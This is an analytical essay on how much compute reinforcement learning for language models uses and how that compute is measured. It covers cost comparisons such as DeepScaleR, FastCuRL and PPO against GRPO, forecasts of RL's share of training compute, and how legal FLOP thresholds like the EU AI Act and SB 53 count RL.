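| 24K | About 230 | 128 × 16 | 0.47 million | 32 | 43% |

Two entries are inferences. The card gives 43% for the end of the 16K stage but 38% for the start of the next, so the 43% is probably an error. The card also doesn't give the step at which training ended, but *FASTCURL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 1,750 steps, which leaves about 230 for the last stage.

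The public training log wrongly shows only 400 to 500 steps for the 8K run because of a fault in moving the data. According to a correction in DeepScaleR's repository, the original run had 1,600 steps, more than the 1,040 before the cap went up. The team probably let the 8K run continue and later went back to the checkpoint from step 1,040. The other 560 steps would add 23% to the number of rollouts, and it is unclear whether the 3,800 hours include them.

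DeepScaleR took 1,750 steps. The baseline has 4.6 times as many, and each takes 4.0 times as many GPU-hours. How much of that 4.0-fold difference comes from longer rollouts depends on the number of rollouts per step in the baseline. The description of the baseline gives only the cap and the step count, so the table includes three possible values for rollouts per step. DeepScaleR averaged 1,440.

| Rollouts per step in the baseline | Factor from steps | Factor from rollouts per step | Factor from GPU-hours per rollout |
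|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.6 | 0.36 | 11.3 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| 2,048 | 4.6 | 1.42 | 2.8 |

DeepScaleR's cap averaged about 14K tokens over all its rollouts, so a 32K cap is 2.3 times as high. If rollouts lengthened in proportion, GPU time per rollout would grow 2.3-fold if it scales linearly with length and 5.2-fold if it scales quadratically. The team could therefore have assumed either 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per step. In both cases, most of the saving comes from fewer steps and shorter rollouts, and much less comes from group size.

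DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per step. If the baseline assumed 1,024, correcting it would reduce the 70,000 hours to 35,000 and the saving to a factor of about nine. If it assumed 2,048, the correction would reduce the hours to 17,500 and the saving to a factor of about five.

### What the starting model had already learned

The smaller number of steps accounts for a factor of 4.6 in the saving and has little to do with raising the cap in stages. R1-Zero's RL began from a pretrained model that had never learned to reason at length. DeepScaleR's began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on R1's answers. That model already had two-thirds of DeepScaleR's final AIME score.

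The same head start affects the comparison with larger models. According to its repository, DeepScaleR beats many open models with 7 billion parameters. The four in the repository's results table score between 13.3% and 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, so the distilled model was ahead of all of them before the Berkeley team trained it.

DeepSeek used 147,000 H800-hours to turn V3 into R1, which is 39 times DeepScaleR's total GPU-hours, on a chip about three times as fast. How much of this to include in DeepScaleR's cost depends on what the estimate is for. Anyone can download the distilled model, so $4,500 is a reasonable estimate of the cost of improving it further, but not of producing a small reasoning model without a stronger one to learn from, which is closer to what an R1-style run would do.

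### The case for raising the cap in stages

The developers raise the cap on rollout length only as the model improves, which saves money and time in the early stages. The argument for this is that a model doesn't need long rollouts while it is still learning from short ones. Khatri and colleagues' results fit this, since their run with a 14K cap improved faster at first, while the one with a 32K cap had a higher fitted ceiling. MiniMax also raised M1's cap in stages.

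The potential saving at the start was large. Song and colleagues found from DeepScaleR's logs that about 42% of the first rollouts hit the 8K cap. With a 32K cap, each could have continued for up to 24,576 more tokens, adding as much as 10,300 tokens to the mean length. Much of that text would have been of little use. In their sample of the distilled model's answers, wrong ones were 2.4 times as long as correct ones.

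However, a cap this low also cuts off some good reasoning, which is then marked wrong. Song and colleagues treat the 42% as wasted training and try to avoid it with FastCuRL, a method that matches problems to caps. They noticed that longer problem statements tend to produce longer answers, so they split DeepScaleR's 40,315 problems by prompt length. Training starts with the short prompts at 8K, continues with the full set at 16K and the long prompts at 24K, and finishes with the full set at 16K.

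The result matches DeepScaleR's 43.1% on the 2024 AIME and averages slightly higher over five benchmarks (57.5% against 56.9%). Both models started from the same distilled checkpoint, which makes this a much better comparison than the one with R1. The cap for the last stage was chosen by experiment, with 16K averaging 57.5% and both 24K and 32K averaging about 56.5%. The difference is small, but it suggests that a higher cap is not always worth the extra compute, at least for a model this size.

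Song and colleagues conclude that they saved more than half the training resources. They base this on training for about 860 steps rather than 1,750, with both counts converted to 128 prompts per step, and on using eight GPUs throughout. The number of GPUs is not evidence of a saving, because eight GPUs running for four days use as many GPU-hours as 32 running for one. The number of steps is better evidence, but it doesn't account for group size.

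According to the settings table, FastCuRL used groups of 8 rollouts in the first three stages and 16 in the last. That comes to about 1.2 million rollouts, slightly less than half of DeepScaleR's 2.5 million. But the paper's text gives a group size of 16 without mentioning any change. If that applied to every stage, the total would be 1.8 million, only about 30% fewer than DeepScaleR. The 860 steps also cover only the schedule the team chose after trying six.

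### What a fair comparison fixes

A fair comparison uses the same starting checkpoint, target score, evaluation and unit of cost for both methods. DeepScaleR's comparison with R1 shows how different starting checkpoints can make a comparison unfair.

The comparison depends on the target score because methods can improve at different rates and stop at different levels. FastCuRL needed half as many steps as DeepScaleR to reach 43.1%, but that ratio may not hold at other scores. A later version of FastCuRL reached 49.6% after about 2,620 steps, and no one has shown whether DeepScaleR's recipe could reach that score or how long it would take.

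Evaluation settings can change a score by as much as training does. Hugging Face's model card lists the distilled model at 28.8% on the 2024 AIME in its results table but at 22.9% at the start of the 8K stage. The lower figure probably comes from a test with an 8K limit, which cut off some answers. Part of the rise to 33% in that stage would then come from the model learning to finish within the limit. The AIME also has only 30 problems, so DeepScaleR's lead of 3.1 points over o1-preview amounts to less than one problem.

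Published comparisons differ most in the unit they use to measure compute. *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the model attempts a problem, reviews its work and tries again. To equalise "total training compute", the paper gives ordinary GRPO six rollouts per prompt and the new method three for each of two attempts. But the new method also uses compute to generate the reviews, read stored memories and run a distillation step, so matching the rollout counts does not equalise total compute.

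Even a careful FLOP formula can leave out computation that matters when comparing methods. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the compute for PPO's updates as 6N FLOPs per token for each pass over the data. It mentions that the critic adds compute but doesn't quantify it, although the critic is the main difference in compute between PPO and GRPO.

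### PPO against GRPO

PPO's critic requires extra computation but can reduce the number of rollouts needed. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, tested this trade-off in more than 1,200 runs at Scale AI. The runs covered simple simulated control tasks, maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, and computer-terminal tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model and a 65,536-token limit. Both algorithms started from the same model and used the same objective and number of rollouts per update.

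PPO generally performed better than GRPO with small batches, but the gap closed as batches grew. On the terminal tasks, PPO did better with 128 rollouts per update, and the two performed equally well by 2,048.

The more PPO relies on its critic's predictions, the less noisy its updates are, but the more any errors in those predictions bias the updates. A larger batch also reduces noise, which makes the critic less useful, but it does not reduce the bias. This explains why GRPO finished ahead of PPO in six of the seven comparisons where PPO relied heavily on its critic, but in only six of the 16 where it relied on the critic lightly.

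PPO compared better with GRPO on longer tasks. In the control task Pendulum, when episodes lasted five actions, GRPO beat the heavy-reliance variant of PPO with a batch size of four. When episodes lasted 200 actions, GRPO needed a batch size of 65,536 to match it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that when the compute budget is small, the critic saves more compute than it uses because it reduces the number of rollouts needed. With a large budget, GRPO can match PPO using less training compute. A comparison at a single batch size can therefore favor either method. The terminal results are the most relevant to current agent training but the least certain, because the researchers ran each setting only once.

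Whether PPO or GRPO uses less compute can also depend on whether compute is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. Without a reference model, GRPO takes 8N FLOP per token, while PPO with a critic as large as the model takes 14N, so PPO uses fewer FLOP only if it needs less than 57% as many tokens as GRPO. In the earlier worked example with 3% utilisation in generation, learning took 23% of the GPU-hours. A critic would roughly double that part, so PPO would use fewer GPU-hours if it needed less than about 81% as many tokens. If it needed 70%, it would use more FLOP than GRPO but fewer GPU-hours.

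### Matching only the learner's computation

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* compares ordinary GRPO with a replay method at equal learner FLOP, which includes the compute for weight updates but not for generating rollouts. In each step, the replay method generates as many new rollouts as ordinary GRPO and adds half as many stored ones to the update. A comparison at equal steps would favour replay, because it trains on more tokens per step.

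With a 4-billion-parameter model, replay's average accuracy was 0.75 points higher than GRPO's when both runs had used the same learner FLOP, even though the replay run had used only 86% as many prompts. The researchers call this comparison conservative because the replay run had also generated fewer tokens, so it could train for longer if the runs were matched on total FLOP.

Cutting generation does reduce total compute, but only slightly. About half of the generated rollouts survived filtering, so if the discarded rollouts were as long as the others, GRPO used roughly 4N FLOPs on generation and 6N on learning for each trained token. Cutting generation by 14% would then lower the total by about 6%.

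Replay saved a smaller percentage of GPU-hours than of training steps. It reached GRPO's final average accuracy after 151 steps instead of 200, about a quarter fewer. But its steps averaged 241 seconds, compared with 194 for GRPO on the same number of GPUs, so by these averages it used only about 6% fewer GPU-hours. To match GRPO on the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts, replay needed 31% fewer steps and about 14% fewer GPU-hours.

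These savings are also uncertain because results varied between runs. After 200 steps, average accuracy over three runs was 29.4% with replay (standard deviation 2.3 points) and 27.8% without it (standard deviation 1.0 points). A single run on an 8-billion-parameter model, with a smaller batch, showed almost no gain.

Replay adds work to the learner, while dynamic sampling adds it to the generator, so counting only learner FLOP would understate the compute that dynamic sampling uses. The researchers say that comparing the two methods requires total compute, and they leave this comparison to future work.

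### A 7-billion-parameter model for $4.71

Some savings come from running the same kind of training on cheaper hardware. In *PocketRL*, Du (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL in under eight hours on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. The training cost $4.71, less than 9% of the cost for comparable models.

Such a card has too little memory for standard training. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which comes to 112 gigabytes for this model. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. PocketRL cuts training memory by 84%, which would reduce the 112 gigabytes to about 18.

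It does this partly by compressing each layer's gradient and optimiser data into a much smaller set of numbers, chosen to fit the inputs the layer receives. It also stores the weights at 16-bit precision, with an extra half byte per weight to track rounding errors. Without that record, rounding would erase many of the small changes RL makes. Generation uses the same 16-bit weights, so the card doesn't need a second copy.

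None of this reduces the number of rollouts or the 2N FLOP needed to generate each token, but the dollar cost falls because the run fits on one card that rents for about $0.60 an hour. *LoGRA* (2026), which also compresses gradients, reports training a 27-billion-parameter model for more than 1,100 steps on a single eight-GPU machine. Ordinary Adam would have needed more memory than the machine had.

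The $4.71 run and DeepScaleR's $4,500 run used different models and hardware and were very different in size, so their costs don't show that RL became almost a thousand times cheaper in under two years. Even an H100 at its full 16-bit speed could do only 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in eight hours, enough for about 500 million tokens at 8N, and an RTX 5090 is slower. If DeepScaleR's rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, it used about 10 billion tokens. Du's comparison with similar code bases is more informative. Du reports a saving of more than 77% per training step for a 27-billion-parameter model.

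### What a paper needs to report

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* reports its compute use in unusual detail. A single run with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 112 H100-hours, while the whole project took about 2,500, including longer runs and failed jobs. Model size and step count are not enough to estimate a run's compute. The 0.6-billion-parameter model took 40 H100-hours and the 1.7-billion-parameter model only 28, mainly because the smaller model generated longer rollouts, averaging 2,086 tokens at step 200 against 1,191 for the larger model.

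To reproduce a run's cost, a reader needs the following:

- the starting checkpoint, including any stronger model whose outputs it learned from
- the number of active parameters and the type of attention
- the number of generation rounds and of weight updates, counted separately
- the prompts per round and the group size, for each stage if they changed
- the length cap at each stage and the mean rollout length over the whole run
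- the total tokens generated and trained on, including discarded rollouts, prompts and tool output
- any extra passes, such as a critic, a reference model or recomputed probabilities
- the type and number of GPUs, the hours each group of them was reserved, and the hourly price
- the score reached, with the test's length limit, the number of attempts per problem and the number of training runs
- the GPU-hours spent on failed runs and on choosing the settings, separate from the final run

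## Reinforcement learning in estimates of frontier training compute

The largest developers publish almost none of the details in that list. Regulators and researchers who track AI progress still want to know how much compute each model took to train, and they usually work with a single FLOP total for the whole training process. Until September 2024, leaving out RL changed that total very little, since most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). RL has since become a large part of some totals, and it is usually the least certain part.

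### A forecast from o1 and o3

In May 2025, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote that RL compute could keep growing faster than total training compute for perhaps another year.

Josh You started from a graph of AIME scores against training compute that OpenAI showed when it announced its reasoning model o3. On the graph, o3 has ten times as much compute as its predecessor, o1. The presenters did not say whether this was RL compute or total compute. You thinks it was almost certainly RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25%. A model with so little total training compute would probably do very badly on AIME problems. OpenAI released the two models four months apart, so RL compute seemed to be growing tenfold every three to five months.

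The graph shows a ratio but no absolute amount of compute. To estimate that amount, he used Ege Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL training of DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. He acknowledged that this comparison was weak, because o1 was probably the larger model and either company could have had the more efficient training method. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less RL, but he doubted that they were good guides to o1 because both were first trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models.

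The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He argued that RL was still well below this, quoting a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $200 million buys 10²⁶ FLOP.

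Total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL accounts for most of a developer's training compute, it can't grow faster than the total, so its growth has to slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. Josh You expected this to happen by 2026 and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. He also said that a shortage of suitable problems could stop the growth earlier, and that better data or algorithms might explain most of the progress up to then.

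### Moving the baseline

The date at which RL catches up depends on where it started. If RL compute grows tenfold every m months and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, then:

months until they meet = log₁₀(largest run / RL compute) / (1/m − log₁₀(4)/12)

The table assumes that the largest runs used 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025.

| RL compute in May 2025, FLOP | Shortfall | If tenfold every 3 months | If tenfold every 5 months |
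|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 17 times | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 170 times | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| 6 × 10²² | 1,700 times | April 2026 | March 2027 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 17,000 times | August 2026 | September 2027 |

Josh You's baseline was 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The settings that DeepSeek later disclosed imply about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for R1-Zero, about 100 times less, if its responses averaged 4,000 tokens. Starting from this lower figure, RL compute would have to grow by an additional factor of 100 to catch up with the largest training runs. That would add 6 to 10 months if the largest runs stayed the same size, or 7 to 13 months if they kept growing.

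The correction to R1 does not imply the same correction for o1, though, because OpenAI had far more hardware than DeepSeek and could have used any of the amounts in the table. The disclosure removed the main reason for choosing 6 × 10²³ but gave no reason to choose another figure.

The unit of compute also matters, because a shortage of chips stops developers from expanding RL, and RL uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero was about 100 times too high in FLOP but only five times too high in GPU-hours. A fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold step and takes two to three and a half months, so the same forecast made in GPU-hours would barely have had to change.

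### RL overtakes pretraining at smaller developers

The compute used for RL can match the compute used to pretrain the base model while still being far less than the industry's largest runs use. The best examples come from companies that started from a model someone else had trained.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, announced its model Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The marketing agency Digital Applied says that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must have used at least about 5% of the pretraining compute. Composer 1 came out in late October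 2025, so the release dates suggest a twentyfold increase in a little over three months, faster than the growth Josh You inferred from o1 and o3.

Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into Cursor's own further training and RL. That is about 5.7 times the compute used for the base model, Kimi K2.5, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor added 1.6 to 3.3 × 10²⁵. The upper estimate for the total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of 10²⁶.

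The 85% does not give RL's share, because Cursor also continued pretraining the base model on code. It is also unclear whether the company counted FLOP or GPU time, which could give very different shares, as the estimate for Beam's RL suggested.

So the forecast was roughly right about when RL would stop being a small addition, at least for these developers. It assumed this would happen at the top of the industry's range, but the public cases are all far below that. Cursor has also turned back to pretraining. In its post on Composer 2.5, the company writes that its next model is a larger one trained from scratch with ten times the total compute.

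### GPT-5

GPT-5's training compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI has disclosed little about the model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the series to use less than its predecessor. The explanation is that RL for reasoning let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

Post-training spending can rise relative to pretraining spending because pretraining gets cheaper or because developers do more RL. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. Post-training would go from 1% to 10% of pretraining spending, even though the developer spends the same amount on it.

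OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good RL tasks, and that competition from other labs gave it a reason not to wait. Larger models also take longer to run through each task.

Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's RL compute at 10% to 200% of its pretraining compute. This 20-fold range produces only a 2.7-fold range in total training compute, from 1.1 to 3 times the pretraining compute. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it would rise from 10% to 200% of pretraining compute in about five months, so an outsider who misjudges OpenAI's progress by a few months could arrive at either end of the range.

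These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI expects that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. It leaves open whether to count compute from a larger model used to generate training data for a smaller one.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes to train.

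The figure appeared alongside an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to him. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post by a user of the forum LessWrong, McCandlish then clarified on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and RL. It is still unclear whether "RL" covers generating rollouts or only updating the weights.

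Suppose a developer counts 10²⁶ FLOP, half of it for RL updates, but leaves out generation. If the model generates each token once and trains on it once, generation adds a third to the RL figure, and the true total is 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap can be much larger for agent tasks. Generation accounted for 89% of the computation in the simulated retail conversations described earlier. At that share, the true total would be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is close to a worst case, because the retail count probably included a lot of repeated text.

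Anthropic's statement also says only "most", so its largest models could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, points out in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that the company first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit precision, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After the announcement, he halved the hardware figure and suspected that the training had used 16-bit arithmetic. Anthropic's statement doesn't show which precision it used, and an 8-bit operation takes about half as much chip time as a 16-bit one.

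Anthropic's budget is also a poor guide to the size of these runs. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. On H100s at $2 an hour and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $185 million, or 0.5% of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate. At 3% utilisation it would still be less than 5%. The rest of the money can go to experiments, other models and serving customers, so fourfold growth in spending is compatible with almost any trend in the size of a single run.

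Some researchers have suggested tracking pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits on development. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article. AECI is Anthropic's index of results on a range of capability tests.

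| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI built them on a similar base, and yet they score 15.5 and 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss and scores below both. Anthropic's own models show a smaller gain of the same kind, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at nearly equal loss.

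If o3 used ten times o1's RL compute, that increase came with a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 15.5 points for the step from GPT-4o to o1. This comparison is weak evidence, since the test settings differed between models and more than the amount of RL may have changed. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards RL, which could be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

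### What the legal thresholds count

Under the EU's AI Act, the rules for models with systemic risk apply by default once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes compute for all work meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL is not among the examples, but it plainly fits the description. The European Commission also tells providers to count the compute used to generate synthetic text they discard, which suggests that every rollout counts, including those never used in training.

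Counting the compute used to generate rollouts could push a model over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and 1.6 × 10²⁴ of RL updates totals 9.6 × 10²⁴. Generating the rollouts adds at least 0.53 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to at least 1.01 × 10²⁵. A company that builds on another's model can also become a provider, and the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for this at a third of the compute used to train the original model. Composer 2.5, at 5.7 times the original's training compute, would far exceed that threshold.

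California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other changes to an earlier model. Anthropic supported the law. According to IT之家, McCandlish called its threshold a starting point and said relying on it alone had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains more efficiently.

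A threshold in FLOP counts operations in pretraining and RL equally. They may not be equally useful to a developer, and the best measurements of their relative usefulness so far come from chess.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

In experiments published in July 2026, Shen and colleagues used chess because it let them repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. The last stage was RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL amounts.

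Their joint scaling law predicts the share of puzzles a model solves at the first attempt:

R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute in FLOP. The first term is the expected score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The second is the change in score from using more or less RL than that, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

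Models with lower pretraining loss tend to score higher after RL, and this relationship strengthens as RL continues, from a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Models pretrained on more tokens also gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size has a weaker effect on that gain.

The researchers used the law to search for the best split between pretraining and RL for budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. RL's best share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, and larger models were the best choice at larger budgets. RL's share also rose with budget in the measured runs, from 5% to 32% in the best runs of a 20-million-parameter model. Starting RL early from a weak model gave worse results because the extra RL did not make up for the missing pretraining.

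This trend follows partly from the shape of the formula, which tends to favour RL as budgets grow. Every tenfold increase in RL adds the same amount to the score, while each tenfold increase in pretraining lowers the loss by less than the one before. But Khatri and colleagues found that RL gains flatten towards a ceiling, and Shen and colleagues say that their straight line is only an approximation for runs still far from that ceiling. Stronger models already fell below the line on the easiest puzzles.

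The shares also measure FLOP rather than GPU-hours. If RL runs at 3% utilisation and pretraining at 30%, an RL share of 28% by FLOP takes 80% of the GPU-hours. A developer who pays by the hour would therefore probably choose less RL than the chess results suggest.

The answer also depends on the goal of training. RL clearly raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. More pretraining could improve that second measure more than RL does. On hard puzzles, RL raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

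Chess differs from the work of a frontier model in ways that could matter a great deal, so a figure such as 28% can't be assumed to apply to GPT-5. The chess models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, with no ordinary language. A program could check every move exactly with very little compute, and there were plenty of puzzles. The largest budget in the search was 10²¹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times smaller than 10²⁶.

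The two effects of pretraining seem more general than the percentages. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study on maths with a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored better after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. They did not work out the best split for this model. Cursor also found that lowering the pretraining loss improved later RL performance (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). This may be one reason for the company to train its next base model itself.

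### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, doubts that developers can keep improving models by increasing RL compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares RL compute with inference compute, which a developer can increase by letting a finished model reason for longer. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. In his view, RL has produced impressive gains because RL compute started from a very low base, and further increases of this size will soon be impractical. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money each time somebody uses the model.

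Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that, in these graphs, about 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from around 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from around 33% to 66%. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL compute must grow 10,000 times to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

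The result is very sensitive to those readings. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL, a gain of 60 points needs about 4,300 times more RL, not 10,000. If the true rise was 38 points, the multiple is about 1,400, and if it was 28, about 19,000. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so the hundredfold ranges are also estimates. Ord's other comparisons, between o1 and o3 and between o3 and GPT-5, are broadly consistent with his figure but rest on equally little data.

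Epoch AI also objects that the slope is not fixed. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the final recipe had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO. These experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show how much the algorithm can matter but not what OpenAI achieved. If OpenAI has since doubled its own slope, the 60-point gain would take only about 66 times more RL, and RL would be slightly better than inference by this measure. Epoch AI thinks an improvement is likely, since OpenAI had little reason to make RL more efficient while it was a small part of total compute.

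They agree that for a task a model can already solve with enough reasoning, using more inference often seems more efficient than doing more RL. But RL can also make a model capable of tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, which a comparison at equal scores leaves out. Ord replies that RL does this largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs, so the developer pays for the RL once but for the extra tokens each time the model is used.

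Epoch AI accepts that too but expects the burden to shrink. Reaching about 27% on the maths benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 was more expensive per token, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, by a factor of about three in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Some of this drop may be specific to benchmarks, which tend to overstate the ability of small models trained on the outputs of large ones.

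### One reward for an ever longer rollout

Ord's second argument directly concerns rollout length. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he points out that pretraining gives the model feedback at every token, while an RL rollout of tens of thousands of tokens may earn only a single reward.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08. Spread over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, one bit is 0.0001 bits per token. Over an agent rollout of 100,000 tokens, it is 0.00001.

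A constant compute disadvantage relative to pretraining would not make RL scale badly. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, each further tenfold increase in compute could still bring the same gain as the last. Returns get worse during training only if the disadvantage grows, which it does if rollouts keep getting longer.

Suppose the mean length rises in proportion to the number of updates, S. The cost of each update then rises in proportion to S, and the cost of the whole run in proportion to S²:

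C ∝ 1 + 2 + … + S ≈ S²/2

If each update uses a fixed number of rollouts, rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates S, and compute per rollout is proportional to length, then total compute grows with S², so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the updates. If attention dominates the computation, compute per rollout grows with the square of its length, total compute grows with S³, and 100 times the compute allows only 4.6 times the updates.

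R1-Zero is a fair test because DeepSeek's graph shows its responses growing at a fairly steady rate. If they started at 500 tokens and grew by one token per step, the first 800 steps would need 720,000 tokens for each rollout slot in the batch, and the first 8,000 would need 36 million. Ten times as many updates would therefore take 50 times as many tokens, or 100 times as many if the responses had started from zero.

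If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of updates, growth of this kind halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Ord found the same factor of two between RL and inference. This may be a coincidence, since there is no particular reason why ten times more updates should raise scores as much as ten times more inference.

The argument holds only while rollouts keep growing. Developers can stop the growth with a length cap or a penalty, and once the mean length is steady, 100 times the compute again allows 100 times as many updates. Limiting length does little harm when the model has learned to produce longer rollouts than the task needs. It may not be possible in agent tasks, because harder tasks often need more steps, and Mechanize expected the average rollout to grow fivefold in a year.

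The number of updates or bits is also a poor measure of learning. An update from a long rollout can teach the model to solve a problem it could not have solved in a short one. Although RL gave o1 very little information compared with pretraining, o1 still scored far above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index.

A developer can also keep the information per token from falling as rollouts lengthen by giving more than one reward per rollout. If an agent rollout of 50,000 tokens is divided into 50 steps with feedback on each, the model gets 50 signals instead of one, and a later task with 100 steps gives it 100. Longer rollouts still require more compute per update, so 100 times the compute would still allow only 10 times the updates, but each update would draw on 10 times as many signals. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly in this way, with written feedback on particular mistakes in the middle of a task.

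The comparison of PPO and GRPO by Wei and colleagues somewhat supports this. PPO's critic predicts the reward at each point in a rollout, which spreads one final reward over many steps. The critic helped most when episodes were long.

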